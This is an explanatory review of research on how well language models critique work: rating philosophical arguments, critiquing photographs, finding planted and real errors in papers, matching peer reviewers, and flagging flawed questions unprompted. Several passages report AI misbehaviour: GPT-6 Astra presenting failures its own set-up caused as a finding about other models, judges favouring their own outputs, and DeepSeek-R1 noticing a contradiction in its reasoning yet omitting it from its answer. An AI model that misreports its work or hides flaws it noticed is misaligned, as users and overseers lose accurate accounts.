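Experts can agree on what a translation should say, but philosophers have no accepted method for settling whether utilitarianism is true, so it is less clear what an expert's rating of a philosophical critique would measure. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) argue in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* that people can still judge arguments when they cannot agree on conclusions. For example, one objection to utilitarianism is that it gives strange results when there are infinite amounts of happiness to add up. Utilitarians and their critics can agree that this objection is hard to answer, that it is less central than the objection that consequences are not all that matters, and that it hardly counts against someone who defends utilitarianism only for finite cases.

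The dataset has 951 critiques of 442 short texts, called positions, on subjects such as ethics, decision theory, philosophy of mind, politics and AI safety. Sources for the positions include books, blogs, magazines and students' coursework. Models wrote 478 of the critiques. Experts rated every critique from 0 to 1 on seven scales and usually spent 5 to 15 minutes on a short one.

| Scale | What it measures |
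|---|---|
| Centrality | How much of the position would collapse if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | The share of the critique that is true |
| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can work out exactly what it argues |
| Dead weight | The share that contributes nothing to the argument |
| Single issue | Whether it keeps to one objection |
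| Overall | Its quality, all things considered |

Centrality times strength gives the share of the position that the critique refutes. A critique that completely refutes claims carrying half the weight of a position scores 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Raters start from this product and adjust it for insight, errors and clarity to get the overall score. Adding a bad argument to a good one lowers correctness but doesn't change the product. The product therefore rewards serious objections, somewhat as recall does, while correctness penalises false claims, somewhat as precision does.

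### A plausible objection that fails

One position claims to bridge the gap between "is" and "ought", the supposed impossibility of deriving a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. It runs as follows:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything she believes is true.
3. So Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is plausible but mistaken, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes and could be true even if nobody had any moral obligations. In the same way, "Tom believes the earth is flat" can be true even though the earth is round. Another critique is aimed at the second premise. If all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, then people ought to do whatever she believes they ought to do, which is a moral claim.

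| | First-premise objection, three experts | First-premise objection, Claude Opus 4 | Second-premise objection, three experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Strength | 0.00–0.10 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Correctness | 0.00–0.20 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Clarity | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.90–1.00 |
| Overall | 0.00–0.05 | 0.9 | 0.95–1.00 |

Like the experts, Claude Opus 4 rated the first objection as clear and central to the position, but it wrongly judged that the objection worked. It noted that the premise is grammatically a description of a belief, but then concluded that the belief's content "smuggles in" a moral claim. Cooper and colleagues describe reaching a wrong conclusion with little reasoning, as the model did here, as a fairly typical failure. Showing the model worked examples led to more thorough reasoning and prevented some of these failures.

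### Measuring mistakes in ranking

The main measure, the weighted pairwise ranking error, uses only the overall scores. It takes two critiques of the same position and asks whether the model puts them in the same order as the expert. If the expert's scores are *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub>, with *r*<sub>1</sub> the higher, then

- error = 0 if the model also scores the first critique higher,
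- error = (*r*<sub>1</sub> − *r*<sub>2</sub>) / 2 if the model scores them equally,
- error = *r*<sub>1</sub> − *r*<sub>2</sub> if the model scores the second critique higher.

The errors are averaged over all pairs for a position, then over all positions. Suppose an expert and two models rate three critiques.

| Critique | Expert | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
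| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Each model gets one of the three pairs in the wrong order. Model 1 reverses B and C, which the expert rated almost equally poor, so its error is 0.1 / 3 = 0.03. Model 2 ranks B above A, even though A is the only good critique, so its error is 0.6 / 3 = 0.20.

Because only the order of the scores counts, a model can badly misjudge a critique without increasing its error. If Claude Opus 4 had given the second-premise objection 0.95, the pair from the Aunt Dahlia example would have added nothing to its error, even though the model overrated the other objection by about 0.9. Cooper and colleagues therefore also report an absolute error, a weighted average of the differences between the model's scores and the expert's, with half the weight on the overall score.

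The absolute error has the opposite weakness because it depends heavily on how high a model's scores are in general. The experts' average overall score was only a little over 0.3. When the team tried the mean squared error, a similar measure, only a few leading models beat a rater who gave every critique that average.

### Which models rate arguments well

The table shows both errors for some of the models. Guessing has a ranking error of 0.173, and always choosing the wrong order would double that, to about 0.346. The third column gives each model's ranking error as a percentage of this maximum, so guessing comes to 50%.

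| Model | Ranking error | Share of the maximum | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 | 23% | 0.211 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 26% | 0.222 |
| o3 | 0.094 | 27% | 0.236 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.103 | 30% | 0.291 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 | 33% | 0.319 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.118 | 34% | 0.375 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.143 | 41% | 0.318 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 | 42% | 0.365 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.148 | 43% | 0.360 |
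| GPT-5 nano | 0.152 | 44% | 0.312 |
| Guessing | 0.173 | 50% | – |

The ranking mostly follows general ability. Newer models usually beat older ones from the same company, and larger ones beat smaller ones, as with the three versions of GPT-5. Cooper and colleagues had thought the ranking might not follow ability, because companies also train models to please users and to avoid questioning widely accepted ideas. The margins of error are about 0.02, so neighbouring models are often too close to rank. The small open Qwen3 models scored about the same with 4 billion parameters (0.142) as with 30 billion (0.139).

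The two measures rank some models differently. Gemini 2.5 Flash ordered critiques better than Gemini 2.0 Flash, but its absolute error was larger. GPT-5 nano's ordering was close to chance, yet its absolute error was slightly smaller than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Cooper and colleagues are not sure which measure is better. Order matters more for picking the best of several critiques, and absolute scores matter more for deciding whether a critique is good enough to act on.

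Extended reasoning made little difference to the ranking error. Ten comparisons paired a model using extended reasoning with the same or a closely related model without it. The error fell in six, rose in three and stayed the same in one, with an average fall of about 0.001. With extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4's error rose from 0.098 to 0.112, while Claude Opus 4's fell from 0.099 to 0.094.

In mathematics and code, by contrast, reasoning models found far more errors. Cooper and colleagues suspect that companies train extended reasoning mainly on problems with checkable answers and that the skill does not carry over to philosophy. Another possible reason is that the models without extended reasoning also worked through each scale in writing before giving a score, so the comparison is between more and less reasoning. The newest model tested was GPT-5, from August 2025, and later models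 may gain more from extended reasoning.

All of these results are about rating existing critiques. A model could recognise the flaw in the second premise when a critique points it out but never find it on its own. The model-written critiques in the dataset were disproportionately weak, but this is poor evidence of how well models write critiques, because the team chose some of them for being hard to judge. They looked for critiques that their best model judges disagreed on, or that those judges rated highly, whether rightly or wrongly. This makes the test harder for the models that served as judges and for similar models, as with the bugs that contractors planted against an existing critic.

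Cooper and colleagues warn that a model could score well on the dataset without following the arguments, by picking up on cues such as length and style. The long critiques that the team wrote themselves are almost always strong and have a recognisable style. The raters did not see who had written a critique, but they could often tell when it was a model, so style may have influenced their ratings too.

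### How far the experts agree

Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, and her ratings are the standard for the model ranking. There are 1,458 ratings, so at least 444 critiques have only one rater. On the 209 critiques that Caspar Oesterheld also rated, his absolute error against her first ratings was 0.139, compared with 0.208 for GPT-5. Two other experts also came closer to her ratings than GPT-5 did.

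For a more thorough check, four experts rated the same 52 critiques and two more rated some of them. They then spent seven or eight hours discussing their differences, with instructions to change a score only in response to an argument, not just because others disagreed. Before the discussion, their ratings differed from the final average by 0.08 to 0.13. Afterwards, they differed by 0.06 to 0.07, while GPT-5's ratings differed by 0.17. This comparison slightly favours the experts, since each expert's final rating is part of the average.

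Much of the initial disagreement probably came from oversight. Cooper's first ratings differed from the final average by 0.123, and the difference fell to 0.077 when she rechecked most of them before any discussion. Most of the other large disagreements arose because the experts read a position or critique differently or expected different amounts of detail. They could agree on the strength of a critique even when they held opposite views about its conclusion.

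Three large disagreements remained after the discussion. One was over a critique of the claim that poverty does not make people less free because only interference by others can do that. The critique was that someone born without legs and someone whose government removed their legs at birth are equally unfree to walk. Four experts gave it overall scores of 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78, depending on how convincing they found the comparison. Another disagreement was over the objection that forced ethnic mixing of neighbourhoods violates people's right to choose where they live. Scores for this critique ranged from 0.13 to 0.70 because the experts disagreed about whether the position had already taken that loss of choice into account.

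For critiques like these, a model's distance from one expert is a poor measure of its skill. A model that gave the first critique 0.70 would match two experts exactly and miss Cooper's rating by 0.35. Agreement with the experts is a better measure in cases like Aunt Dahlia, where all three gave nearly the same scores and could explain why. Even then, the experts used the same rubric and discussed their differences, so their agreement shows that they applied the rubric consistently. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other philosophers might apply it differently.

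### Photographs and the human baseline

When competent people disagree, researchers can measure how much they disagree and compare models with that level of disagreement. Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues (2026), in *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?*, did this for photographs. They took 1,227 posts from a Reddit forum where photographers ask for criticism and kept the three highest-rated critiques of each photo. The critics were forum members, who may or may not have been experts. Nine models that can read images then critiqued the same photos.

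The team compared each model's critiques with the closest matching human ones. For the human baseline, they compared each person's critique with the other two for the same photo. They used four standard measures of text similarity, and higher scores mean more similar texts on all four.

| Measure | What it responds to | Nine models | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | Shared words in the same order | 0.128 to 0.147 | 0.147 |
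| BERTScore | Words with similar meanings in context | 0.055 to 0.103 | 0.114 |
| SBERT cosine | Similar topics overall | 0.594 to 0.649 | 0.514 |
| BLEURT | Equivalent meaning, as in translations | −0.932 to −0.601 | −1.077 |

On two of the measures, every model's critiques resembled the human critiques more than the human critiques resembled each other. This doesn't show that the models critique in a more human way than people do, because a long critique that mentions everything will overlap with almost any other critique of the same photo. The models mentioned composition in 98–100% of their critiques and mood in 61–83%, compared with 48% and about 11% for people.

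Length alone could raise the scores above the human baseline. People wrote 54 words on average, while the models wrote 101 to 151 when asked for 50 to 150. When the team asked Gemma 4, a 31-billion-parameter model from Google, for 30 to 60 words, its ROUGE-L score rose from 0.147 to 0.163 and its BERTScore from 0.103 to 0.164, both above the human figures. Models that saw only the photographer's title and description scored just 0.03 lower on the topic measure, on average, than models that also saw the photo.

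Ghiasvand and colleagues then had four models judge whether a model's critique or a person's would be more useful to the photographer. The table shows how often each judge preferred the model's critique. The last two columns give the average over the judges for longer and shorter critiques.

| Critiques by | GPT-4o | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5 | Average, 50–150 words | Average, 30–60 words |
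|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 81% | 38% | 12% | 9% | 35% | 28% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 95% | 78% | 73% | 52% | 75% | 58% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 91% | 84% | 79% | 67% | 80% | 61% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96% | 95% | 94% | 84% | 92% | 79% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 99% | 97% | 85% | 94% | 86% |

All four judges ranked the stronger models well above the small one, which is fair evidence that critiques of photos improve with general capability. Whether a small model beats a person depends almost entirely on the judge. Some of the models' advantage came from the length of their critiques, and under the shorter length limit, Claude Opus 5 preferred people's critiques to those of Qwen and Gemma. No person judged usefulness in this study, so we don't know which critiques the photographers would have preferred.

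Two people rated 150 pairs of critiques from 1 to 5 for how similar they were in substance. They gave the same score to only 32% of the pairs, and their ratings correlated at 0.43. The four judges' ratings correlated with theirs at 0.53 to 0.58, so each judge agreed with the people more than the people agreed with each other.

This is less impressive than it sounds. Suppose each person's rating is a mixture of a judgment they share and independent noise of the same size. A judge that captured the shared part perfectly would then have a correlation with either person of

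√(correlation between the two people) = √0.43 ≈ 0.66.

So a judge can score higher than the agreement between people and still fall short of the best possible score. The same applies to any test that treats agreement between experts as the ceiling for a model.

### Models that prefer their own work

Using a model as a judge also raises the question of whether it favours its own output. *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations*, an earlier study of summaries, compared the scores a model gave its own summaries with those it gave to others. If GPT-4 gives its own summary a score of 3 and Claude's a score of 2, Claude's share of the total is 2 / (2 + 3) = 0.4. A share below 0.5 is not enough to show bias, because GPT-4's summary may be better, and someone else has to judge the quality of both to find out.

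The research group Epoch AI gave models tasks that its employees do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results as it would grade an employee's. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met the standard for employees.

An outside judge can also catch mistakes that a model misses in its own work. In an earlier round of the same project, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the other models' abilities, although its own set-up had caused them.

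Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which more advanced models were no less biased toward their own work and were sometimes more so. Stronger models may therefore not rate their own arguments more accurately, even though they do so for other people's.

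## Errors in scientific papers and agreement with peer reviewers

Journals and conferences ask other researchers to review a paper before publishing it. These reviewers look for errors, but they also judge whether the work is new, important and clearly explained. Researchers can therefore score a model that critiques papers by the errors it finds or by how closely its reviews resemble human reviews, and a model can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

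### Errors planted to undermine a claim

Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, tested whether models can find an error that invalidates one of a paper's main claims. They started with 623 papers accepted at ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, each planted errors as follows:

1. The model listed the paper's main claims.
2. For each claim, it rewrote one or more passages so that the claim no longer held, while keeping the text coherent.
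3. A fresh copy of the model removed changes that were not real errors, and then those it considered too easy to spot.
4. Another fresh copy, told that the paper contained an error, searched for it. Xi and colleagues discarded every error it found.
5. The team picked one remaining error per paper at random.

Only 5% of GPT-5's 9,154 errors passed the filters, compared with 32% of Gemini's 4,025, mostly because GPT-5 rejected far more of its own errors as too easy. The final set has 713 paper-error pairs, 448 from Gemini and 265 from GPT-5. People checked 59 errors from each model and accepted 53 of Gemini's and 57 of GPT-5's as valid.

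The critic reads the altered paper and returns up to ten passages, with the most serious error first. It scores if any of them matches a passage that the planted error affects. A match requires either the approval of a model judge or a similarity above 0.5, where

similarity = 1 − (word changes needed to turn one passage into the other) / (words in the longer passage).

If the longer passage has 25 words and nine changes would make the two identical, the similarity is 1 − 9/25 = 0.64, which counts as a match. In 253 cases that people also judged, this rule correctly gave credit for 62 of the 63 errors that critics had found and wrongly gave credit in six other cases. The rule checks only the location, so a critic that picks the right passage for the wrong reason still gets credit.

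The table shows how often each model found the planted error, depending on how many of its passages count.

| Critic | Passages listed, on average | First only | First three | First six | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8.5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 30.0% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 7.7 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 28.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 4.8 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 21.5% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.4 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 20.1% | 21.5% |
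| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.8 | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.4% | 19.8% |

Gemini is 3.5 points behind GPT-5 when three passages count and 19.3 points behind when all passages count, largely because it usually listed only about four. Gemini listed an average of 19 passages for each error it found, compared with 22 for GPT-5 and 25 for Claude. As in PROBE, the models differed more in how much they reported than in how often a report was right.

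The filtering makes each model's own errors harder for that model to find, but GPT-5's errors were harder for every critic. Gemini found 23.4% of its own errors and 13.6% of GPT-5's. GPT-5 found 44.0% of Gemini's errors and 30.9% of its own, even though a copy of GPT-5 had missed all of those during filtering. GPT-5 may have found some of them by luck on a second attempt, and the final scoring was also more lenient than the filter.

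Newer models have scored higher on other planted errors. For *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted wrong formulas, false claims, faulty reasoning and flawed experiments in papers from eight fields. With a single prompt, GPT-5.5 found 59.8% of the errors and Claude Opus 4.7 found 54.3%, while four smaller or cheaper models found between 15% and 31%. GPT-5.5 reached 71.6% as part of OpenAIReview, a program that has a model read one passage at a time and keep a running summary of definitions and claims. These errors may be easier to find than those in *FLAWS*, so the scores do not show how much models have improved.

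### Errors that authors admitted

Planted errors can differ from the mistakes researchers make, so Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, collected real ones. Their test, SPOT, draws on withdrawn preprints and on PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published papers. The team kept only errors that each paper's authors had acknowledged. The 83 papers contain 91 errors, of which 59 led to corrections and 32 to retractions. They consist of 37 faulty equations or proofs, 27 duplicated images, 18 mismatches in data and nine errors of other kinds.

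A model's answer counts only if it gives the right location and a second model classifies it as describing the known error. OpenAI's o3 had the highest recall (21.1%) and precision (6.1%). Gemini 2.5 Pro followed with 10.1% and 3.1%, and none of the other eight models had a recall above 6.0%. The models were also inconsistent from run to run. Across four runs, o3 found 37.8% of the errors at least once. By the same measure, it found 62.6% of the faulty equations and proofs but none of the duplicated images.

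In many of the false alarms, the model had misunderstood the paper. In a chemistry paper, o3 objected that the authors recommended an acid concentration of 0.006–0.016 M but used 0.2 M. The recommended range was for the final mixture, and 0.2 M was the concentration of the acid before mixing. In a geometry paper, o3 and Gemini criticised only the one section that the real error did not affect.

As in PROBE, valid findings missing from the reference set count as false alarms. Gemini noticed that another chemistry result gave a surface area in square centimetres instead of square metres, which was probably a real mistake. Son and colleagues believe such cases are rare, but *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) found many small mistakes in published AI papers. Its checker reported 316 possible mistakes in 60 papers. Human reviewers confirmed 263 of them, a precision of 83.2%,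 but considered only 86 of those substantive. A precision of 6% on SPOT may therefore partly reflect how few mistakes are serious enough to force a correction. The same problem affects *FLAWS*, where a critic uses up one of its ten passages if it reports a real mistake by the authors.

Scores on part of SPOT have since risen. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested systems on 29 faulty equations and proofs from 26 papers in mathematics and computer science. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them (55.2%). Google's tool, which divides a paper into parts and uses more computation on the harder ones, found 26 (89.7%). In one paper, Gemini accepted a false claim about a class of mathematical spaces, while the tool constructed a counterexample.

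Jayaram and colleagues list these scores beside the original 21.1%, but that score covers every kind of error and comes from a stricter grader. On the 48 SPOT errors that do not depend on figures, o3 had already scored 34.6%. Some of the withdrawal notices may also be in the newer model's training data, and Google's tool can search the web. The results are still good evidence that a current system can find serious errors in proofs, though they include no count of false alarms. In a survey of authors who tried the tool at two conferences, 56% of respondents at one and 65% at the other considered its feedback mostly or entirely factual.

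### Why planted and published errors may differ

Both tests included Gemini 2.5 Pro, although SPOT used a preview version. The model found 19.8% of the planted errors and 10.1% of the published ones. Its recall was 13.7% on the 48 published errors that do not depend on figures, with a standard deviation of 8.6 percentage points between runs. Since SPOT also requires a correct description of each error, the remaining gap does not show that published errors are harder to find.

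Planted errors could be easier to find than an author's own mistakes because they change only a few passages. The rest of the paper still describes the original work, so a critic may notice a contradiction without understanding the subject. An author who makes a mistake in a proof usually builds the later results on it, so they don't contradict it. Finding the mistake may also take specialist knowledge that is rare in training data.

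*FLAWS* filters out errors that a strong model can find, but SPOT has no such filter. Some of SPOT's errors, such as mislabelled samples in a figure, are obvious to an attentive reader. Like other reference sets of errors that people noticed, SPOT probably lacks the errors that are hardest to find.

### How far human reviewers agree

Another problem with measuring agreement with reviewers is that reviewers often disagree with one another. The NeurIPS conference on machine learning has tested this twice by sending some papers to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes the 2014 test, which included 170 of 1,678 submissions.

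Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report the larger test of 2021. The two committees made different decisions on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. Each committee accepted about 22.7%, so random decisions would have differed on

2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 35.1%

of papers. About half of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other. The committees agreed even less about the best papers. One picked 29 for a talk or other special recognition and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

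The two committees' average scores for the same papers had a correlation of 0.586. By the same calculation as for the ratings of photo critiques, even a model that captured the committees' shared judgment perfectly would correlate with either committee at only about √0.586 ≈ 0.77.

### Model ratings and conference decisions

Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro review 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, another machine-learning conference. The conference had rejected 100 of them and accepted 100 as posters and 100 as talks. All three models rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones, with median ratings of 6 versus 4 for GPT and Claude, and 8 versus 6 for Gemini.

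The reported test statistics fit a sample of 150 papers better than one of 300. If the sample was 150, GPT rated the accepted paper above the rejected one in about 79% of pairs, Claude in 75% and Gemini in 69%, counting ties as half. The figure for human reviewers would be 92%, but the conference used those same human ratings to make its decisions, so the comparison unfairly favors the human reviewers.

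The human reviewers rated papers chosen for talks reliably higher than posters, but none of the models did. This is only weak evidence that models cannot recognise outstanding work, because the two NeurIPS committees also barely agreed on which papers were outstanding.

Nguyen and colleagues used the number of comments instead of a rating. They paired strong ICLR and NeurIPS papers with weak ones, as judged by citations, reviewers' scores and decisions, and checked whether the weak paper drew more comments. They chose papers from the top and bottom of each measure, so telling them apart is easier than judging typical submissions. The table compares these results with the same critics' results on planted errors.

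| Critic | Planted errors found | Pairs in which the weaker paper drew more comments |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, single prompt | 31.0% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash in OpenAIReview | 55.8% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast in OpenAIReview | 52.6% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in OpenAIReview | 68.1% | 74% |
| GPT-5.5 in OpenAIReview | 71.6% | 83% |

GPT-5.5 did best on both measures. DeepSeek found many more planted errors when it read the paper passage by passage, but its number of comments became a worse guide to the paper's quality. It wrote about 13 comments per paper in OpenAIReview, compared with only about four with a single prompt, and many of the extra comments may have concerned details that any paper would have. Part of the drop could also be due to chance, because the comparison rests on 74 papers and the 80% is the best result among the single-prompt critics.

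### What people and models criticise

Even when a model's rating matches the reviewers', its reasons may differ. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez sorted the weaknesses listed in the reviews they studied into 14 themes. Models more often criticized papers for comparing their method with too few alternatives, while human reviewers more often criticized the amount of computation required.

*Beyond Human-Likeness* (Yang, Thelwall and He, 2026) compared human reviews of 11,560 ICLR 2025 papers with reviews by Gemma 3, an open model with 27 billion parameters. Gemma's reviews listed about 13 weaknesses each, twice as many as a human reviewer's. Larger matters, such as a paper's contribution, assumptions or limitations, made up 45% of the human criticisms and 38% of Gemma's. Gemma's criticisms more often included an explicit reason. Its questions more often connected several parts of a study,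 while human reviewers' questions more often pointed to a specific improvement.

Asking Gemma to review like an expert did little to close these gaps. In a sample of 600 papers, the share of criticisms about larger matters rose from 38% to 41%, still short of the human 45%. Its arguments went from more elaborate than people's to much more elaborate. Gemma also labelled the criticisms for this comparison, and a check found that it agreed with a person on only 65–80% of the labels. Most of the differences were in the same direction when a more accurate model did the labelling, but their exact size is uncertain.

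These studies show that models raise different points, but not whether those points are good. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* by having 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The scientists also chose the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

| Reviewer | Correct criticisms | Correct, significant and well supported |
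|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human reviewer | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The models could make at most five criticisms per paper, while people could make as many as they liked. Kim and colleagues consider this a stricter test for the models, but the limit also lets a model leave out its minor points. In total, 544 of the best human reviewers' criticisms met all three standards, compared with 259 of GPT-5.2's. When two scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed on whether it was correct 86% of the time and on its significance only 60% of the time.

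About 26% of the models' criticisms matched nothing a human reviewer had raised. Of these, 82% were correct, compared with 84% of the rest, and a somewhat smaller share were highly significant.

### Whether reviews repeat the same points

A conference assigns several reviewers to each paper partly because they notice different problems. In Kim and colleagues' study, a second human reviewer raised 25.8% of the first reviewer's points and a model raised 27.1%, so replacing one person with one model would reduce the variety of criticism very little.

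Different models repeat each other's points more than different people do. When Kim and colleagues compared every point in one review with every point in another, 21% of the pairs matched for two models and 3% for two people. These percentages exaggerate the difference because the models' reviews were shorter. Multiplying each percentage by the average number of points in a review gives about 0.9 matches per point for models (0.21 × 4.2) and 0.3 for people (0.03 × 8.8), so the models repeated each other roughly three times as much.

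Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, looked for the same pattern in reviews that conferences and journals had received, including 299,168 from ICLR. A model listed the problems in each review and matched them across reviews of the same paper. The overlap between two reviews is

overlap = problems in both reviews / problems in the shorter list.

If one reviewer raises eight problems, another raises five, and they share one, the overlap is 20%. At ICLR, the average overlap rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027. A third review added an average of 5.46 new problems for 2027, down from 6.12 for 2026.

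Gusev then used a detector to flag reviews that a language model had probably written or edited. For the 2026 and 2027 conferences, two flagged reviews of a paper overlapped by 4.5 points more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper. Similar wording explains little of this difference, since having a model rewrite human reviews raised their measured overlap by less than one point. Among reviews from before ChatGPT, those with the highest detector scores did not overlap noticeably more than the others.

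This is fairly good evidence that model-assisted reviews are more repetitive, but it does not show that the models caused the whole increase. Overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%. The detector may have missed some assisted reviews, and it flagged 39.5% of human reviews that a model had only polished. People who use models may also differ from other reviewers in ways that affect what they criticise.

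### Which result should count

If a critic finds most planted errors but raises different points from the reviewers, the disagreement alone is weak evidence against the critic, because human reviewers also raise mostly different points from one another. Reviewers can also miss serious errors. Some papers in SPOT had passed peer review before readers found the errors, so a critic that exactly reproduced the reviewers' comments would probably have missed those errors too.

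Finding known errors should therefore count for more than agreeing with reviewers when the critic's job is to check a paper's proofs and data, especially if the errors come from real papers. But high recall does not show that the critic's other objections are worth an author's time. An expert has to check those, including the ones no reviewer raised, as the scientists in Kim and colleagues' study did.

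Planting an error in a paper cannot show whether the paper is important enough to publish. Agreement with reviewers is more relevant to that question, but a model's agreement should be compared with that of a second group of reviewers. If a model disagreed with a NeurIPS committee on 23% of decisions while accepting the same share of papers, it would be as consistent with that committee as another human committee was.

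## Flaws that models notice but do not mention

In most tests of critique, researchers tell the model to look for flaws. Users seldom ask an assistant to check their questions for mistakes, so the model has to notice a flaw on its own and then mention it. A model that says nothing may have missed the flaw, or noticed it and answered anyway. OpenAI's work on the discriminator-critique gap first raised the idea that models know about problems they don't mention. Researchers can now look for such cases directly, because many reasoning models show their chain of thought.

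### The same flaws with and without a request to check

*Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 1,200 maths problems with planted flaws, giving each problem once on its own and once with an instruction to check for errors. In one problem, a library has 50 books: half in English, 10% in German and the rest in Spanish. The next detail given is that 20% are in German. A model scores if its response points out the contradiction.

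| Model | Flaws reported when asked to check | Flaws reported when not asked |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 74.2% | 4.0% |
| GPT-4o | 57.4% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67.7% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 68.8% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.9% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 70.0% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | 57.2% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3-235B with reasoning | 70.1% | 35.3% |

With reasoning off, increasing Qwen3 from 8 to 235 billion parameters raised the rate at which it pointed out flaws by 10 points when it was asked to check and by only 4 when it was not. Turning reasoning on barely changed the rates when the model was asked to check, but raised them at both sizes when it was not.

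Some of the difference between the columns arises because the instruction makes a model look harder and hints that there is something to find, not because the model had already noticed the flaw. But in some cases the model had clearly noticed it. One problem says that Mariah used a quarter of a 364-yard skein of yarn, which would be 91 yards, but also says that she used 182 yards. DeepSeek-R1 noted the contradiction several times in its reasoning, decided to ignore the fraction, and gave a total based on 182 yards without mentioning the contradiction in its answer.

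The difference also appears when questions come with images. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Multimodal Models Actively Recognize Faulty Inputs?*, tested ten models. On average, the models reported 39% of flaws when asked to check and 8% when not. GPT-4o's rates were 55.1% and 4.7%. Size had a mixed effect. The 32-billion-parameter version of aya-vision beat the 8-billion one by 14 points when asked, but by 0.3 points when not. Qwen2.5-VL got worse with size when asked and slightly better when not.

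### Does training matter more than size?

*MMPCBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, August 2026) is a larger test of unprompted critique, in which 14 models received 3,146 flawed combinations of text and images. The flaws include contradictions, missing information, vague requests and questions nobody could answer from the material. In one case, the text asks about a structure in the base of the skull, but the image is a geometric diagram. GPT-5.2 confidently named a structure, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 pointed out the mismatch and asked what the user wanted.

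A model gets credit only if it points out that something is wrong, so correcting a flaw without mentioning it counts as a miss. On average, the models reported 33.2% of the flaws. They reported 71% of the unanswerable questions but only 12% of the contradictions between two images.

The main score also takes account of how well a model explains the flaw and deals with it, each rated from 0 to 2:

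score = detection rate × (explanation / 2 + remedy / 2) / 2.

The largest Qwen3-VL model detected 60.0% of the flaws, with ratings of 1.47 and 1.69, so it scored 60.0 × 0.79 = 47.4. The 8-billion-parameter version detected 53.3% and scored 38.7. Scores differed by less than 10 points between models of the same family and by more than 30 between some families. Li and colleagues conclude that a family's training matters more than model size.

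That is plausible, but comparing model families cannot settle it, because they differ in training data, in how they process images and in whether they reason before answering, as well as in how their makers trained them to respond to users. Only Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 appear at several published sizes, and the largest Gemma has 27 billion parameters against Qwen's 235 billion. Li and colleagues describe Gemma as nearly stagnant, but its score rose from 10.0 at 4 billion parameters to 18.1 at 12 billion, then fell slightly to 17.6 at 27 billion. The initial rise was almost as large as Qwen's over its whole range of sizes. A direct test would train models of the same size in different ways.

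The main score also does not account for false alarms. Li and colleagues ran a separate test of seven of the models on 639 valid inputs, each paired with a flawed version. The last column shows balanced accuracy, calculated from their figures.

| Model | Flaws reported | Valid inputs wrongly challenged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 58.8% | 18.8% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 55.7% | 20.3% | 67.7% |
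| Qwen3-VL-8B | 52.6% | 21.8% | 65.4% |
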